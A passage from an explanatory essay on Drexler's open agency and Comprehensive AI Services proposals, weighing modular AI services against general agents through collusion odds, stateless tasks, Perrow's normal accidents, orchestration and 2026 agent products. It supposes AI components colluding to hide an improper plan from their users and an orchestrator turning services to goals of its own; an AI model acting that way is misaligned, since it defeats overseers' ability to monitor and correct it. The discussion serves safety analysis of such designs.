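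The open agency model doesn't specify how capable each component is. Drexler stresses that it describes roles rather than the systems that fill them, and that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill every role. His related proposal for "role architectures" also relies on language models that can play diverse roles. The open agency model is therefore an argument for separating duties and doesn't require small specialised models.

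If the components are this capable, they might cooperate against the people using them. Drexler replies that large conspiracies are harder to maintain because any member can defect, and that developers can deliberately make the models different from one another. Suppose an improper plan needs ten components, and each would expose it with probability 0.2. If they behave independently, the plan stays hidden with probability

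$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11.$$

If all ten always behave alike, it stays hidden with probability 0.8. Copies of one base model given different prompts would presumably fall between these extremes. Evidence that even unrelated models share many mistakes is a reason not to assume independence, although shared mistakes aren't the same as collusion.

Drexler's answer also depends on restricting communication between components. He considers this practical because developers can choose whether language models exchange messages or keep a lasting memory.

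### Short tasks without memory

Some forum writers have compared Drexler's proposals to *stateless* microservices, which keep no record of one request when they handle the next. Developers would divide the work into subtasks as small and short as possible, pass information between them in a fixed format, and erase a model's memory after each subtask. One advocate claims that this would fix most problems of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

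The same advocate gives the example of an aircraft factory. A model receives sensor readings from one assembly bay, along with written instructions for the final assembly of one aircraft, and sends commands to the robots. The model's state is reset when the aircraft leaves the bay, so it would have little opportunity to pursue a plan lasting several months, at least through its own memory. Some of the aircraft exist only in a simulator, which lets engineers check for errors that they can't measure on a real wing.

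But the factory as a whole still needs a record of which aircraft to build and which parts to order. Microservice systems usually keep such records in a database, and a composed system working on a long project has to keep its plan somewhere too. Any component that can read and edit the plan can continue what an earlier one began, so erasing a component's memory limits that component much more than the system.

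Dividing the work this way may also be very hard. In a discussion about using AI to stop other, dangerous AI systems, an engineer who had led a team building a large microservice application at Google objected that even a well-defined flow of data is difficult to design. His application had a few dozen components that made limited use of machine learning, and it still took many design meetings to get the architecture, reliability and speed right. He thought a bombing raid on a data centre might divide into subtasks if nobody resisted, but that law enforcement needed far too much flexibility to be divided this way.

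The advocate largely accepted this. He replied that factories could copy a successful design, but that millions of people might have to build the frameworks in which the models worked. That much work is a serious disadvantage if a competitor can give the whole job to a general agent with a paragraph of instructions. Neither had tested the idea on an open-ended task, but the engineer's doubt fits the results on dividing work, which were worst when decisions depended closely on each other.

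### Normal accidents

Another argument for small modules comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are a normal result of running certain systems for long enough, and identified two properties that make them likely. A system is *complex* if its parts interact in ways that operators can't easily see or predict. It is *tightly coupled* if a change in one part quickly affects others and leaves little time to intervene. A nuclear power station has both properties.

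People who apply this theory to AI suggest several ways to loosen the coupling. A system could load a specialised module only when a task needs it and then remove it, much as a nuclear fuel plant keeps little enriched uranium in one place. It could pause between modules so that people or software can look for problems. Developers could also test or replace one module at a time. These writers consider general models more dangerous because such models contain more knowledge that someone could misuse. They accept that modules would still need to be aligned.

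Perrow's theory also gives reasons for caution. His idea of complexity concerns interactions, and dividing a system creates more of them. Among $n$ components, the number of pairs that could affect each other is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

which is 6 for four components and 66 for twelve. If every agent can write to a shared transcript, most of those pairs may matter. The refund desk avoids much of this because each case moves in one direction and the payment code can stop it, so the modules do help there. A dozen agents that send each other requests at machine speed could be both more complex and more tightly coupled than one model. Components that are each safe can also be harmful in combination, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) notes that checks on single steps may miss this.

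### A general agent in the middle

Someone or something has to decide which services to use for an unfamiliar task. Critics of Comprehensive AI Services argue that this takes a broad understanding of the world, so an AI orchestrator may become the general agent that the design was meant to avoid, and could then use the other services for goals of its own. One critic argues that the whole approach faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

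Defenders reply that the orchestrator could itself consist of bounded services, with one interpreting the request, another suggesting plans and a third estimating their costs. Translation shows that broad understanding doesn't require long-term goals. For important decisions, Drexler expects the system to offer people options instead of guessing what they want. In his talk, he gave the example of a military commander who asks for plans with different trade-offs between military effect, civilian deaths and international opinion.

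This reply works in principle, but it depends on the divided orchestrator being nearly as good as an undivided one, and on how much people decide for themselves. Critics imagine a company whose AI adviser does nearly all the chief executive's thinking. A defender compares this to following a navigation app while checking that the road isn't closed. The critics answer that the AI would effectively be the chief executive, and the person would be more like a board of directors, able to stop the AI but not running the company.

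In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his 2023 review of the report, Drexler expects the most versatile services to interpret people's intentions and coordinate other models. He expects them to end up functioning like aligned general agents, though with a structure that makes them easier to monitor and correct. That structure may well be an advantage, but such a system would no longer be narrow in any ordinary sense.

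### Competition between tools and agents

Even if bounded services are safer, companies may prefer agents, as the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A *tool AI* only provides information or predictions and leaves the action to a person. Gwern gives two reasons why agents would outcompete such tools. First, an agent can act without waiting for a person, which is worth money wherever speed matters. Second, agents should be better at learning and prediction, because the methods that let them choose actions also let them choose which data to study, what to compute next and when to consult an outside source.

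If an agent takes 500 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to approve each one, approval takes almost 17 hours. If only one action in 50 needs approval, it takes 20 minutes. A company would therefore have a strong incentive to let the agent take most actions without approval, even if it kept control of the important ones.

Drexler can accept much of this, because his services include agents. A self-driving car, for example, plans and acts, but its task is bounded. The harder question is whether competition also favours agents with open-ended goals. He argues that competition gives little reason to hand over strategic decisions, because they unfold slowly enough for people to compare options and because the people in charge won't want to give up power. In his 2023 review, he wrote that he knew of no persuasive argument that powerful single agents were more valuable or safer.

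One reader offered the counterexample of an agent told simply to earn money for its owner, with almost no supervision. The owner could benefit enormously, and would still want the agent even though it might be bad for everyone else. In his review, Drexler concedes that language models may have made general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people will probably build them despite what he sees as their reduced value.

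By 2026, this concession looked sensible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents as increasingly common across industries, for work including research, software engineering and customer service. Gwern was right about the direction of the market. The growth of agents doesn't settle the dispute over open-ended goals, because an agent that repairs a program or answers a customer still has a task that ends.

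### One model for many services

In his 2019 report, Drexler assumed that different tasks would mostly need different systems. Networks that recognised faces were distinct from networks that played Go or translated French, and he thought it would be surprising if one architecture were best for all of them. He also found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge.

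Drexler focuses on modularity, but Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose correction appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 208*, expects unified general AI that isn't modular. Part of the case for a unified system is that one model trained on everything can share what it learns between tasks and develop whatever internal structure works best. A system made of separate parts has to pass information across boundaries that its designers chose in advance.

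Language models have so far been evidence for the critics' view on this point. Drexler acknowledges in his review that he had envisioned specialised systems, whereas a single general technology now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. He thinks this significantly, but not decisively, weakens his argument that general agents would be too complex to build. He still expects developers to specialise general models through prompts and further training, because this can make them cheaper and more reliable.

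His remaining argument is about visibility. A single model doing a complicated job still has to handle every part of the job, so the division of labour moves inside the model, where people can't easily inspect it. Mixture-of-experts models already divide work internally in this way. A composed system makes at least some of the structure visible, which would be a good reason to divide the work even if one model did it slightly better, provided that somebody examines the records passed between the parts.

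### Narrow roles and general models in 2026

The leading products of 2026 resemble Drexler's picture much more in their organisation than in their components. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a typical agent as a general-purpose model acting as a "brain", with tools such as memory, a web browser and control of a computer. Many systems also let this model delegate work to copies of itself or closely related models.

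| | Drexler's 2019 picture | Leading products in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Many specialised systems | A few general models in many roles |
| Source of specialisation | Separate systems trained for separate tasks | Largely instructions, tools and further training |
| Choice of component | Software matches the task to the nearest service | A general model often decides what to delegate |
| New components | A development service trains one | A model can write instructions for another copy |

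A product can do more than its advertised purpose suggests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, covers only products that can perform general-purpose tasks in practice. It excludes agents limited to coding or legal analysis but includes Claude Code, which Anthropic advertises for coding, because it can do other kinds of work by writing and running programs. A single broad tool can thus turn a specialised assistant into a general one. The survey can't show how common narrow agents are because it leaves them out.

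Drexler considers his account largely confirmed. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026) describes compound AI systems as dominant and orchestration as central. He argues that "agentic" workflows organise models around particular tasks and don't amount to autonomous pursuit of goals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits Drexler in *Import AI 441* (2026) with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI through many interacting services.

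This assessment is fair as a description of how people organise AI. But the evidence Drexler cites for the rise of compound systems is the 2024 Berkeley article, whose broad definition doesn't require more than one model. Critics also complain that counting millions of running copies as millions of different AIs hides how few distinct models there are. This matters because his reply on collusion, which he repeats in the 2026 essay, relies on diverse training as well as opposing roles. Copies of one model can have opposing roles, but they all have the same training.

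Drexler also argues in the essay that people can trust a well-organised system even if they can't trust every component. That trust then depends mostly on how the system is organised, including who can approve a plan, which permissions each role has and what the monitors can see. Narrow ability contributes little when a general model fills every role. If a component ignores its instructions, only the limits outside the model still restrict it.

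The retailer could lose some of those limits if it replaced the orchestrating program with a general model that can write instructions for new copies of itself, so that the desk could handle unusual requests. If a customer asked for help with a warranty claim against another company, for example, the model would create a copy to write to that company. The payment code would still enforce the limit of $2,000 a day, but the retailer's inventory of the desk's four models would no longer be accurate.
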